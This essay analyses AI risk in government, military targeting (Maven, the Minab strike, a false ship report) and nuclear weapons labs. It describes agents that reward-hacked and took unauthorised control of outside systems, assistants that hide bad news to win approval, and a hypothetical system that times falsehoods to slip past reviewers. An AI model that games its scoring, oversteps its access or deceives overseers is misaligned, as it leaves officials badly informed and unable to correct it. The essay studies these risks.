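Suppose a ministry trains its assistant on officials' ratings. Officials approve 90% of briefings that support current policy and 60% of those that bring bad news. An assistant that reports fairly brings bad news half the time and earns 75% approval, while one that leaves out the bad news earns 90%. Training on the ratings would favour the second assistant, although nobody wanted it to hide anything. The assistant would only need to learn that approval depends on what officials see, and could do so without any political aim.

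Ministries also set impossible tasks. A minister may ask for proof that a failing programme works, or for savings that leave every service intact. An honest assistant would say the task can't be done, but one that behaved like the agents in July might look for a way to satisfy whoever was checking. If it had access to the programme's records, it might change the figures. Officials could reduce this risk by giving good ratings to well-supported explanations of why a task can't be done.

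However, a model that wants a high score today has no obvious reason to plan for control of a ministry next year. In May, METR had found no clear evidence of long-term power-seeking, and the incident does not provide it. Officials who set the ratings could also use them to steer a reward-seeking model. For example, the late version of o3 mostly kept its promise once it believed the grader valued honesty.

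This protection is limited because lasting influence does not always require a long-term plan. If each copy of an assistant leaves out one unwelcome report to please its reader, two hundred briefings can share a slant that no copy planned. The slant would follow the officials' preferences and would probably shift when the officials changed. Officials would still make the decisions, but with worse information. That would be a serious failure, though much less serious than AI control of a government.

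The problem could get worse if a model sought approval only to avoid retraining until it could pursue some other goal. Højmark and colleagues' definition does not distinguish such a model from one that wants approval for its own sake. The problem could also get worse if a model tried to take over the process that scores it, which in government could mean influencing who reviews its work or what records they see. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that motives centred on scoring well could lead to human disempowerment, but calls its analysis speculative.

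OpenAI's usual safeguards would probably have helped. In preliminary tests, its production instructions and tools cut the agents' tendency to break into systems outside their task by more than 99%. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. A ministry would get this protection only if it kept similar safeguards.

People discovered the episode, which counts against the idea that AI agents can easily hide such activity, but they were slow to understand it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to an earlier run of the same test, in which agents were already using a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the shared service. It made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, a day before the new message board appeared. Hugging Face cut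 the agents off on 13 July, a week before OpenAI connected them to the attack. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last such warning.

Hugging Face also had its own records and a strong reason to look for an intruder, while a minister who receives a slanted briefing may have neither.

### How the incident compares with other evidence

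In October, just before the November forecasts of faster AI progress, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 older studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. It assessed whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property and had results that would hold outside the experiment. It rated loss of control overall as "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but that evidence has serious weaknesses. The rating describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control.

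The review covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the July 2026 break-in. The table matches the review's findings, and later findings, to the four conditions for lasting influence over a state.

| Finding | Condition it supports | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation and self-preservation | A goal or tendency that influence would serve | Weakly plausible |
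| Agency and persuasion | Enough capability | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Enough capability, and failure to correct | Speculative, because two studies conflict |
| Strategic deception | Failure to notice | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Failure to notice, since it could help a model recognise tests | Weakly implausible |
| Reward-seeking in o3 (Højmark and colleagues) | A goal or tendency | Strong for the versions tested, but absent in Olmo 3 |
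| July 2026 incident | A goal or tendency, capability, and failure to correct in time | Strong for hacking, indirect for government |

No study in the review was rated highly for how well its results would carry over to real use. The July incident helps fill that gap, because the agents attacked real systems and nobody had staged the attack to see whether they would. It adds most to the evidence on reward hacking, a form of specification gaming. Uuk and colleagues had found only two studies of reward hacking, and neither confirmed that it arises under natural conditions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

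The incident provides less evidence about deception, because the agents mainly tried to fool an automatic grader. It also provides some evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation, since several agents agreed to end their own runs.

None of the findings in the table supports the remaining condition, access to a lever of power. The agents took technical access that nobody had given them, but controlling Hugging Face's servers gave them no influence over what a government does. An AI system is more likely to get that influence from officials and commanders who choose to use the system.

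## Maven and AI intelligence reports in the 2026 Iran war

American commanders relied heavily on AI to help choose targets in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Their main tool was the Maven Smart System, decision support software from Palantir. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) recounts that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours. Journalists have since reconstructed two serious mistakes from that spring: a strike on a school and a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship.

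### What Maven does

Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other intelligence into a single picture of the battlefield, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Stanley says it also identifies which friendly unit is best placed to strike a target and proposes how to do it, including the direction of attack and the munitions. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven can also suggest targets and help staff rank them. Staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging in one program, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes.

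Anthropic's Claude is one component of Maven, and Defense One (2026) cautions against equating the two. Accounts of what Claude does differ. Albergotti describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets within Maven on the first day.

Most of the military's AI for targeting is meant to find unknown or moving targets. Fixed targets such as bases usually come from lists the military has built over decades. Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, maintains the list for its region, and military lawyers scrutinise it. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers check the targets again. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. A commander then decides whether to strike. According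 to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself.

A human is therefore in the loop for every strike, but how much that helps depends on how much time people have. According to Stanley, American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. If checking one target properly takes two hours, a day's targets need about 85 people working eight-hour shifts. That is a small number for the Pentagon, so the pace does not rule out careful review, but somebody has to assign those people and protect their time. Critics at a Washington hearing in September doubted that this was happening, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

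Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In March the deputy defense secretary ordered the military to make it a formal programme of record, a status that helps secure long-term funding. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Merging systems can help information stuck in one database reach people who use another. But staff also lose separate tools they could have used to check Maven's output, so a single fault can mislead more of them at once.

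The next step is to add agents. Tucker (2026) describes one such project in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* and notes continuing concern about how much power these agents should have and who governs them. A tool like this produces options faster, but it doesn't shorten the time a person needs to check whether a building is still a barracks.

### The strike on the school in Minab

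On the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and reported that it killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A separate UN communication cited information that at least 168 people died. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

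The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. The New York Times (2026) established that a fence separating it from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed that the nearby watchtowers were gone and that the school had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls.

An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends largely on manual entry. The database's replacement is years late. The school was still labelled as a military target when the Defense Intelligence Agency passed the site to Central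 Command.

The military had later chances to catch the mistake. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* says AI targeting platforms can flag old data and prompt users to fetch newer images, so on its account the use of outdated data was preventable. The military's specialists in civilian harm also did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts.

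Journalists have disagreed about how much AI was to blame. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search could have turned up the school. In October, however, Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had included the site in its recommendations for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted the system's recommendations too much.

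Both accounts can be true. People left a false record in the database, Maven turned it into a recommendation, and the recommendation may have given staff a reason not to check again. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI amplifies existing failures in targeting and makes them part of the institution. It is harder to judge whether Maven changed the outcome, because the site was probably already on a list of fixed targets, and planners working from that list by hand might have struck it too.

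The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. The head of Central Command later testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Important questions remain open:

- who dismissed the warnings about old data, and what they knew about this site;
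- whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence;
- whether reviewers compared recent satellite images with older ones;
- whether Claude processed any document about the compound.

Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in civilian use, but it still cannot correct the official database. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that the AI had reduced civilian harm. Those tools were much cruder than the ones used in 2026, so the finding is mainly a reason to measure whether the new checks reduce civilian harm.

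### The report about a Chinese ship

The second mistake began with an intelligence report that a language model had helped to produce. The report, which circulated through the US military in the spring of 2026, falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) of CNN revealed the error and AI's role in it that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

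Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) retells CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard official intelligence report and sent it out.

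The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board it, and aircraft were in the air, when officials examined the report more closely. They discovered the chatbot's part in it and the mistake about the cargo, and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources described the report as "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war.

The story rests on four anonymous sources. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that its destination is also unknown. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, what exactly the analyst asked it, and what made officials look again. The reason they looked again matters most for judging the military's safeguards. The safeguards worked, though late, if a rule required a check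 before anyone boarded a foreign ship, but they nearly failed if one sceptical officer happened to ask a question.

The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Military readers are used to trusting reports in the standard format, and the format gave them no reason to suspect that a chatbot had supplied the central claim. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one suspicious ship in a thousand carries nuclear components, and a chatbot correctly flags 95% of those ships but also wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. A flagged ship would then have only about a 5% chance of carrying nuclear components, because harmless ships are so much more common. But readers who believed the same report came from a careful process that wrongly flags only one harmless ship in 10,000 would put the chance at about 90%.

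| | Minab school | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the false claim | A record that people had not updated for years | A chatbot's misidentification of the cargo |
| What made it credible | Official target coding, then reportedly a recommendation from Maven | The format of an official intelligence report |
| How far it went | A strike that killed 157 people, by the UN mission's count | Aircraft in the air and armed personnel preparing to board |
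| What stopped it | Nothing | A late check of the report |

### Automation bias

Psychologists have studied automation bias for decades, mostly in aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had volunteers monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right and others with no aid. When the aid failed to mention a problem, the volunteers who had it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended the wrong action, volunteers followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments contradicted it and they knew those instruments were reliable.

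People with the aid therefore missed what it did not flag and followed its advice when it was wrong. If Bloomberg's sources are right, staff at Central Command made the second kind of error when they accepted Maven's recommendation of the school. But automation bias can't explain the whole failure. According to CNN's sources, software also showed officials warnings that the data was old, and officials who simply trusted machines would have heeded them. Haste better explains why they dismissed the warnings, which would have slowed them down, while accepting the output that seems to have let them proceed.

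Horowitz and Kahn tested a more military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and gave some of them advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge of AI were the most inclined to over-trust it, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The results also depended on people's confidence in their own ability, the difficulty of the task and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

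The participants were members of the public, who had no training in identifying aircraft and faced no consequences for a mistake. The curve is still worrying for an organisation that adopts AI quickly. About half of Maven's users in September had joined since January, so many may know enough to rely on the system without being able to recognise where it fails. However, soldiers get training that the participants lacked, and experience with Maven differs from general knowledge of AI.

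Three friendly-fire deaths in the 2003 invasion of Iraq were early warnings about automation bias in combat. All three involved the Patriot, an American air-defence system that tracks and classifies incoming objects and can fire at them largely automatically. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, killing both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

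The Tornado case had other causes too. The British inquiry found that the aircraft's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed, that the Patriot's criteria for recognising a missile were too broad, and that the crew had about a minute to decide. A more sceptical crew might still have fired. But operators who have learned to trust a system and have only a minute to overrule it provide much less protection than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests.

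Training can reduce over-reliance on automated aids. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008) reports an experiment in which 24 people used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process. Participants who had experienced the aid's occasional failures during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but some over-reliance remained. The study was small, but its result fits the experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which people relied much less on an always-wrong AI adviser once they could see its mistakes.

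Such feedback is scarce in war. Images taken after a strike can confirm that the missile destroyed the targeted building, but not that the database described the building correctly. The Minab mistake became known because the victims were children and the site was visible in public satellite images. If the outdated record had been for an empty warehouse, Central Command might have counted the strike as a success, and staff would have trusted the next recommendation a little more.

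### What a deliberate falsehood could achieve

There is no evidence that misalignment contributed to either mistake, or that Maven stood to gain from an attack on a school or the chatbot from a raid on a ship. The outdated record in Minab came from people. The chatbot's mistake about the cargo looks like one that language models often make when they draw conclusions from incomplete documents. O'Connor quotes former officials who thought that the AI systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do, and that the people around them may have been unable to keep up.

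The mistakes are still useful evidence of how far a false claim can travel before somebody checks it. One reached its target, and the other put aircraft in the air. A system that misled people on purpose would have some advantages over one that made mistakes. Accidental errors can turn up anywhere, including where people are likely to notice them, whereas a deceptive system could choose a claim that is hard to check, deliver it when staff are busiest, and make it fit what commanders already suspect.

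Suppose four reviewers check each target, and each catches half of all errors. If they work independently, about 6% of wrong targets get through (0.5⁴). If three of them rely on the same outdated record, those three miss the same errors, so there are in effect only two checks and 25% get through. A capable system that knew which record the three used could choose a falsehood that agreed with it, leaving only the fourth reviewer to catch it.

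An AI system that deliberately misreported the ship's cargo would have risked its position for a single raid. Boarding the ship would have revealed the true cargo, and an inquiry would have traced the claim back to the chatbot. A system that wanted to keep its position would be safer telling falsehoods that nobody tests, such as a slightly inflated estimate of a rival's strength.

These cases also don't show how often false claims get through. Newspapers hear about mistakes that kill people or nearly start wars, but they rarely hear about errors that an analyst quickly corrects, and nobody hears about errors that are never discovered. Counting the corrected errors would make the military's checks look better than these two cases suggest, and counting the undiscovered ones would make them look worse.

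An AI system that deceived commanders about a ship would gain lasting influence only if it also affected how much they relied on it in future. The way the military used AI in Iran gives a system an opportunity to do this. According to a Washington Post report cited by Defense One, AI tools helped to gather intelligence, pick targets, plan missions and assess the damage afterwards. These tasks cover the whole control loop that Chin and colleagues describe, so the system helps to produce the evidence that commanders use to judge it.

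The system could benefit from this without lying. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven makes it easy to count the targets struck. A total of 13,000 in 38 days sounds like success, but Iran was still attacking American forces in the region nearly nine months after the war began. A commander who judges AI by the number of strikes will want more of it, whether or not the strikes are winning the war.

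### Does this use undermine Anthropic's argument?

In February, Anthropic said that it would question its assessment if a major government using Claude came to rely heavily on any language model for high-stakes decisions. The Iran war provides evidence of this reliance, though neither Maven nor the ship report is conclusive on its own.

The military relied heavily on Maven. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. It is unclear how much the language model, Claude, influenced the choice of targets. If Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, as The Decoder reports, its influence was large. If it mostly summarised documents about sites that were already on the list, its influence was smaller, though leaving the word "school" out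 of a summary could still get people killed.

In the ship case, a language model almost certainly swayed a high-stakes decision, because its mistake led the military to launch aircraft. But one analyst's use of a chatbot does not amount to heavy reliance by a government, and officials caught the error.

Together these facts meet the condition for reopening Anthropic's assumption, but they don't show that its conclusion was wrong. Anthropic's case rested mostly on the claim that its models have no consistent tendency towards sabotage, and the reporting from Iran doesn't contradict that. The weaker part of the case is the expectation that official caution would limit what the models could do in government. This looked reasonable for legislatures, but the American military doubled the number of Maven's users in about eight months.

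The Pentagon could measure how much the language model influenced targeting by taking a sample of past decisions and asking experienced staff to make them again without the model's summaries and suggestions. If the decisions rarely changed, the model had little influence, but if they often changed, officials could check those cases for slanted advice as well as mistakes. Anthropic could not do this by itself because the records are classified.

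### War as a reason for haste

The rapid spread of Maven during a war raises the possibility that fighting makes governments less careful about AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) sets out several hypotheses about how this might happen. The paper covers all conflicts except those fought directly between great powers, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a smaller state, such as the American war with Iran.

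They suggest that war makes delay more dangerous, so leaders may deploy an AI system before anyone has established that it is aligned. A government that has lost experienced officials and officers may also let AI take over intelligence, coordination and even decisions, which gives a misaligned system more information and more freedom to act without approval. Finally, war makes mistakes harder to detect and reverse. Leaders who expect early use of AI to bring a decisive advantage may build their forces around it before its faults appear, and systems on several sides of a war may interact in ways that nobody predicted. If something goes wrong, outsiders may not see it, may be unable to tell whether AI was responsible, and may have no safe or lawful way to reach the system to switch it off.

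Kempkey and colleagues also give reasons to doubt each step. A weapon that fails in battle is disastrous for the side using it, so commanders may prefer systems they know to be reliable. Safety measures may turn out to sacrifice little speed or ability, in which case even people in a hurry would have no reason to skip them. AI might strengthen a struggling administration by keeping better records and reducing corruption. Satellite images and AI-assisted monitoring could make war zones easier to observe. And commercial competition may push governments and companies towards early deployment just as strongly in peacetime. Kempkey and colleagues call this argument the most speculative part of their paper and attach no probabilities to it. The argument also depends on smaller states and armed groups gaining access to very capable AI, whereas in the Iran war it was the great power that used Maven.

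The Iran war fits some of these hypotheses. A senior Pentagon official linked the growth in Maven's users to the start of the fighting, and the reported decision to ignore warnings about old data for the sake of expediency is consistent with time pressure. The unpublished inquiry into Minab also shows how hard it can be to establish what part AI played, even when the military has all the records. But the same official said that people wanted Maven once they saw what it could do, which would be true in peacetime as well. The dozens of changes after the strike support the view that a disaster can make commanders more careful.

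Comparing American military commands would help separate the effects of war from general enthusiasm for AI. All of them could get Maven, but Central Command was fighting in 2026 and most of the others were not. If Central Command shortened its tests, waived reviews or gave AI agents wider permissions before the others did, that would be fairly good evidence that the war was the reason.

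## AI in weapons design and the nuclear laboratories

Maven helps commanders use the weapons they already have, while research determines which weapons they will have in ten or twenty years. Since 2025, the three American nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore) have also used commercial language models in their research. They work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the country's warheads.

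### What the laboratories use AI for

In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that all three laboratories share. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) lists mostly civilian uses, such as treating disease and protecting the power grid. It also mentions nuclear security, for which OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from researchers with security clearances. By August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) had moved Venado to a classified network and was running OpenAI's o3 on it for work that included studying how plutonium ages.

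After ChatGPT was installed on a nuclear supercomputer, a staff member named Grider told the journalist Joshua Keating that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". Keating reported the remark in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), which *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has built a team of AI agents called the Multi-Agent Design Assistant. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *AI speeds up fusion target design*, the system turns a designer's plain-language request into the input for a physics simulation. Some agents run the simulations, and others propose new designs based on the results. Livermore demonstrated it on targets for fusion experiments, which have civilian uses, but the laboratory's *DarkStar* (2026) lists it under "AI use for nuclear deterrence". *Meet URSA*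 (2026) describes Los Alamos's own agents for planning experiments and running simulations.

The White House expanded this work in November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*. The order requires the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI agents in one platform, and to review which robotic laboratories and factories could carry out experiments and manufacturing under AI direction. The department then set 26 challenges, seven of which concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. One is to help schedule weapons experiments and steer them in real time, and another is to speed up the handover from weapons designers to producers.

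In September 2026 the head of the NNSA, Brandon Williams, wrote in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026) that Genesis would improve warhead designs, discover new materials and accelerate production. He also wants weapons beyond those in the current programme. He distinguished this work from decisions to use nuclear weapons, which only the President can make, and wrote that AI can support human experts but never replace them. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) hopes to build its own frontier-class models, using data that includes weapons test results.

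### A test vehicle designed with AI

The best-documented product of this work is Aires Tide, a cone-shaped vehicle that measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on its way to a target. It carries no warhead. AI helped design its internal shape and structure and place components such as sensors, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*. Daniel Turner, who leads the project at Sandia, said in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that an engineer might ask for a structure that holds the payload in place without overheating, and the AI then runs simulations, compares the results and offers several options.

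The laboratories designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, roughly five times as fast as the usual time of about two years. NNSA (2026) gives figures of seven times faster and 15 times cheaper than traditional manufacturing but does not explain the comparison. The project also relied on 3D printing and very large computers, so AI accounts for only part of the improvement. Engineers tested the design in wind tunnels, and in May they dropped two smaller versions from 32,000 feet. Sandia calls Aires Tide a demonstrator that is not meant for production.

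In this case, an engineer chose among the options, and physical tests followed. But test vehicles also supply evidence about other designs, and the NNSA plans to use the flight data to improve future systems developed in the same way. If AI places the sensors, interprets their readings and helps to design the next weapon, a mistake in the measurements could make a bad design look good.

Most of the information needed to judge how much AI influences weapons design at the laboratories is classified or unpublished. The laboratories have not announced which warhead components, if any, AI has helped to design, how often engineers reject its proposals, or how they test models for misalignment. The Genesis order sets rules for classification, supply chains and cybersecurity but does not require testing for misalignment. Williams writes that the commercial model's guardrails were specially configured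 for national security work and that only the US government sees its outputs. OpenAI therefore can't monitor this work as it monitors agents on its own computers, except through whatever access its cleared researchers have.

Los Alamos's choice of o3 is another reason for care, because a model that tends to do whatever earns a high score is not well suited to work that is scored by simulations. However, Højmark and colleagues found reward-seeking only in versions of o3 that OpenAI did not release, and Los Alamos may since have replaced o3 with a newer model.

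### Three routes from research to power

A misaligned AI system could gain influence through research in three ways, even though helping with research gives it no authority over a government or an army.

| Route | Access it needs | Ability it needs | Existing test that could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaws in what people build | Design files, simulation code or test data | Predicting which flaws reviewers will miss | Independent code review, separate simulations and physical trials |
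| Designs that people can't check or run without the AI | A leading role in design for years | Designing better than engineers can, without any need to deceive them | Review by engineers who work without the AI |
| New technology that the AI can use itself | Laboratories or networks, and some control over the finished technology | Doing most of the research and hiding what it intends | Tests of how much research a model can do alone |

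Hidden flaws in a weapon differ in how much power they give an AI system. A component that fails in cold weather may help an enemy, but it doesn't give the AI control of the weapon. A secret way to send the weapon new orders would be far more useful to an AI seeking control, provided that the AI, or a successor that knew the secret, could later access the weapon's communications. Many such flaws would be in software, where code review has the best chance of finding them.

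Physical trials usually expose flaws that show up in ordinary use but often miss rare ones. If a flaw appears in one of every 10,000 combinations of conditions, a programme that tries 200 combinations at random has about a 2% chance of finding it (1 − 0.9999^200), and would need about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance. Simulations can run that many trials, but they will reveal the flaw only if they represent it correctly, and an AI system that both designed the weapon and wrote the simulation could leave it out. Engineers therefore have to inspect the design as well as test it.

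AI predictions about nuclear weapons are harder to check because the new data for Genesis will not come from explosive tests, at least for now, according to Scientific American. The laboratories rely on simulations, old test results and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. These experiments can still expose a bad prediction. For example, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used an AI-driven model to predict fusion ignition days before its successful 2022 experiment, which could have proved the model wrong.

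A nuclear laboratory could become dependent on a misaligned AI system even if the system initially sabotaged nothing. The system might produce excellent designs for ten years while fewer and fewer engineers could explain why a part has its shape. If the laboratory then found evidence of misalignment and switched the system off, the laboratory would have weapons it couldn't confidently repair or certify. This dependence would give the system leverage even if it hadn't planned to gain any.

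Some conditions for such dependence already exist. The Cipher Brief's *As America's Nuclear Arsenal Upgrades, Usual Testing is Scrapped* quotes Juliana Hsu, who manages a warhead programme at Livermore, as saying that the United States has designed no new nuclear components since the late 1980s or early 1990s. Her programme uses well-established design knowledge, which people can check against past work. They would have less to compare more novel designs with. Turner says AI spares engineers from setting up simulations, which could take nearly all their time. That is a gain, but junior engineers may also learn where simulations go wrong by setting them up.

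Los Alamos and Livermore have long reviewed each other's warhead work, which can help catch a design that only one team claims to understand. But if reviewers consult the same model on Venado as the designers, they could repeat its mistakes and fail to catch them. A better test would be to give the second team a design with a deliberate fault and see whether they can find it without AI. Grider's remark about dependence suggests this test is worth running, but one employee's impression does not show that staff have lost any skills.

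### When AI does most of the research

The remaining route, new technology that an AI system could use itself, depends on how much research the system can do. Anthropic treats this as a separate danger, which it calls automated research and development. Its February 2026 threat model covers three ways that AI could cause a catastrophe by speeding up research:

- one country could gain a large lead in science, and with it new power to wage war or watch its citizens;
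- AI systems with dangerous goals could use the technology they develop, and people could lose control of civilisation entirely;
- AI could speed up AI research itself, bringing many other risks sooner.

Only the second case requires misalignment. In the first, people keep control of the AI, so aligning it with them would not help the countries left behind.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry apply to models that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, excellent research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Of the threats it assesses, Anthropic considers automated research the most likely to transform the world and the one with the most at stake. But in February it rated this risk from its own models "very low" because they were not capable enough.

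The evidence for that rating came from AI research, the field Anthropic knows best and uses as an early indicator for the others. Opus 4.6 had nearly reached the maximum on most tasks in one set of internal research tests. Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence to a junior researcher if the model had scored below 0.6 in another set, but it scored 0.613. Anthropic therefore relied on a survey of 16 technical staff, none of whom thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, even with better tools. They said it struggled to manage vague, week-long tasks and to decide what mattered.

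METR agreed with the rating, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's evidence alone would probably have led METR to disagree. METR concluded that the risk was very low because of its own tests of the model and because there was no public report that the model had automated a key field. METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its survey as a "no".

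That margin of safety has since shrunk. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk "low" in August but with less confidence, partly because models had reached the ceiling of its best task-based tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that AI had by then sped up the company's research significantly, but had not yet doubled its speed. By November, METR estimated that Anthropic's overall AI progress was about twice as fast as before.

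None of this measures weapons research directly. An AI researcher can often test an idea on a computer within hours, while someone developing a new material may wait months for a sample, so automation will probably reach AI research first. This makes AI research a useful early warning, but Anthropic can't tell from it how much later automation will reach weapons research. A weapons laboratory could also give a model classified data and tools that its developer never tested it with. Anthropic has found that models are steadily improving at simulated weapons development tasks, which is evidence of ability but not of any wish to use the weapons.

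### Wonder weapons and AI as an actor

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Mitre and Predd (2025) consider how such research could affect the balance of power. They list five problems that AI with broadly human-level abilities might create. It could suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", change what national power depends on, help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, act as an independent agent, or make the world less stable as countries compete to develop it.

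A wonder weapon is one that gives whoever gets it first a decisive advantage. One example is an AI-enabled cyberattack so effective that the victim can't strike back. Such weapons are mainly a problem between states, since a government with an obedient AI could use one against its rivals. AI itself becomes an actor when a system is autonomous enough to pursue its own ends, perhaps after escaping its operators' control.

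A misaligned AI could take power through research only if it both invented a decisive weapon and escaped its operators' control to use it. A weapon it couldn't operate would strengthen its government instead, and an escape that gave it no advantage over its operators would be a serious security incident, like the one in July. Keeping the system that designs a weapon away from the networks that control the weapon would make it less likely that one system could do both.

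This kind of separation is hardest to achieve with cyberweapons. The system that finds a weakness in a rival's network can often exploit it too, and may find the same weakness in its own country's networks. By contrast, factories have to build a warhead and soldiers have to handle it before anyone can use it.

Fear of a rival's powerful new weapon could also weaken the precautions. Researchers at Los Alamos argue that American defence planning depends on technology advancing at a predictable pace, so AI could bring strategic surprise, according to Help Net Security's *Los Alamos researchers warn AI may upend national security*. They may well be right, but a government that responds by skipping tests would be at greater risk from its own AI.

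### How a weapon can learn the wrong objective

A weapon can also contain a flaw that no AI system put there deliberately. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that engineers can inspect the explicit rules in conventional software, whereas a neural network learns its rules from examples. It can learn a rule that fits those examples but differs from the one its engineers intended, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

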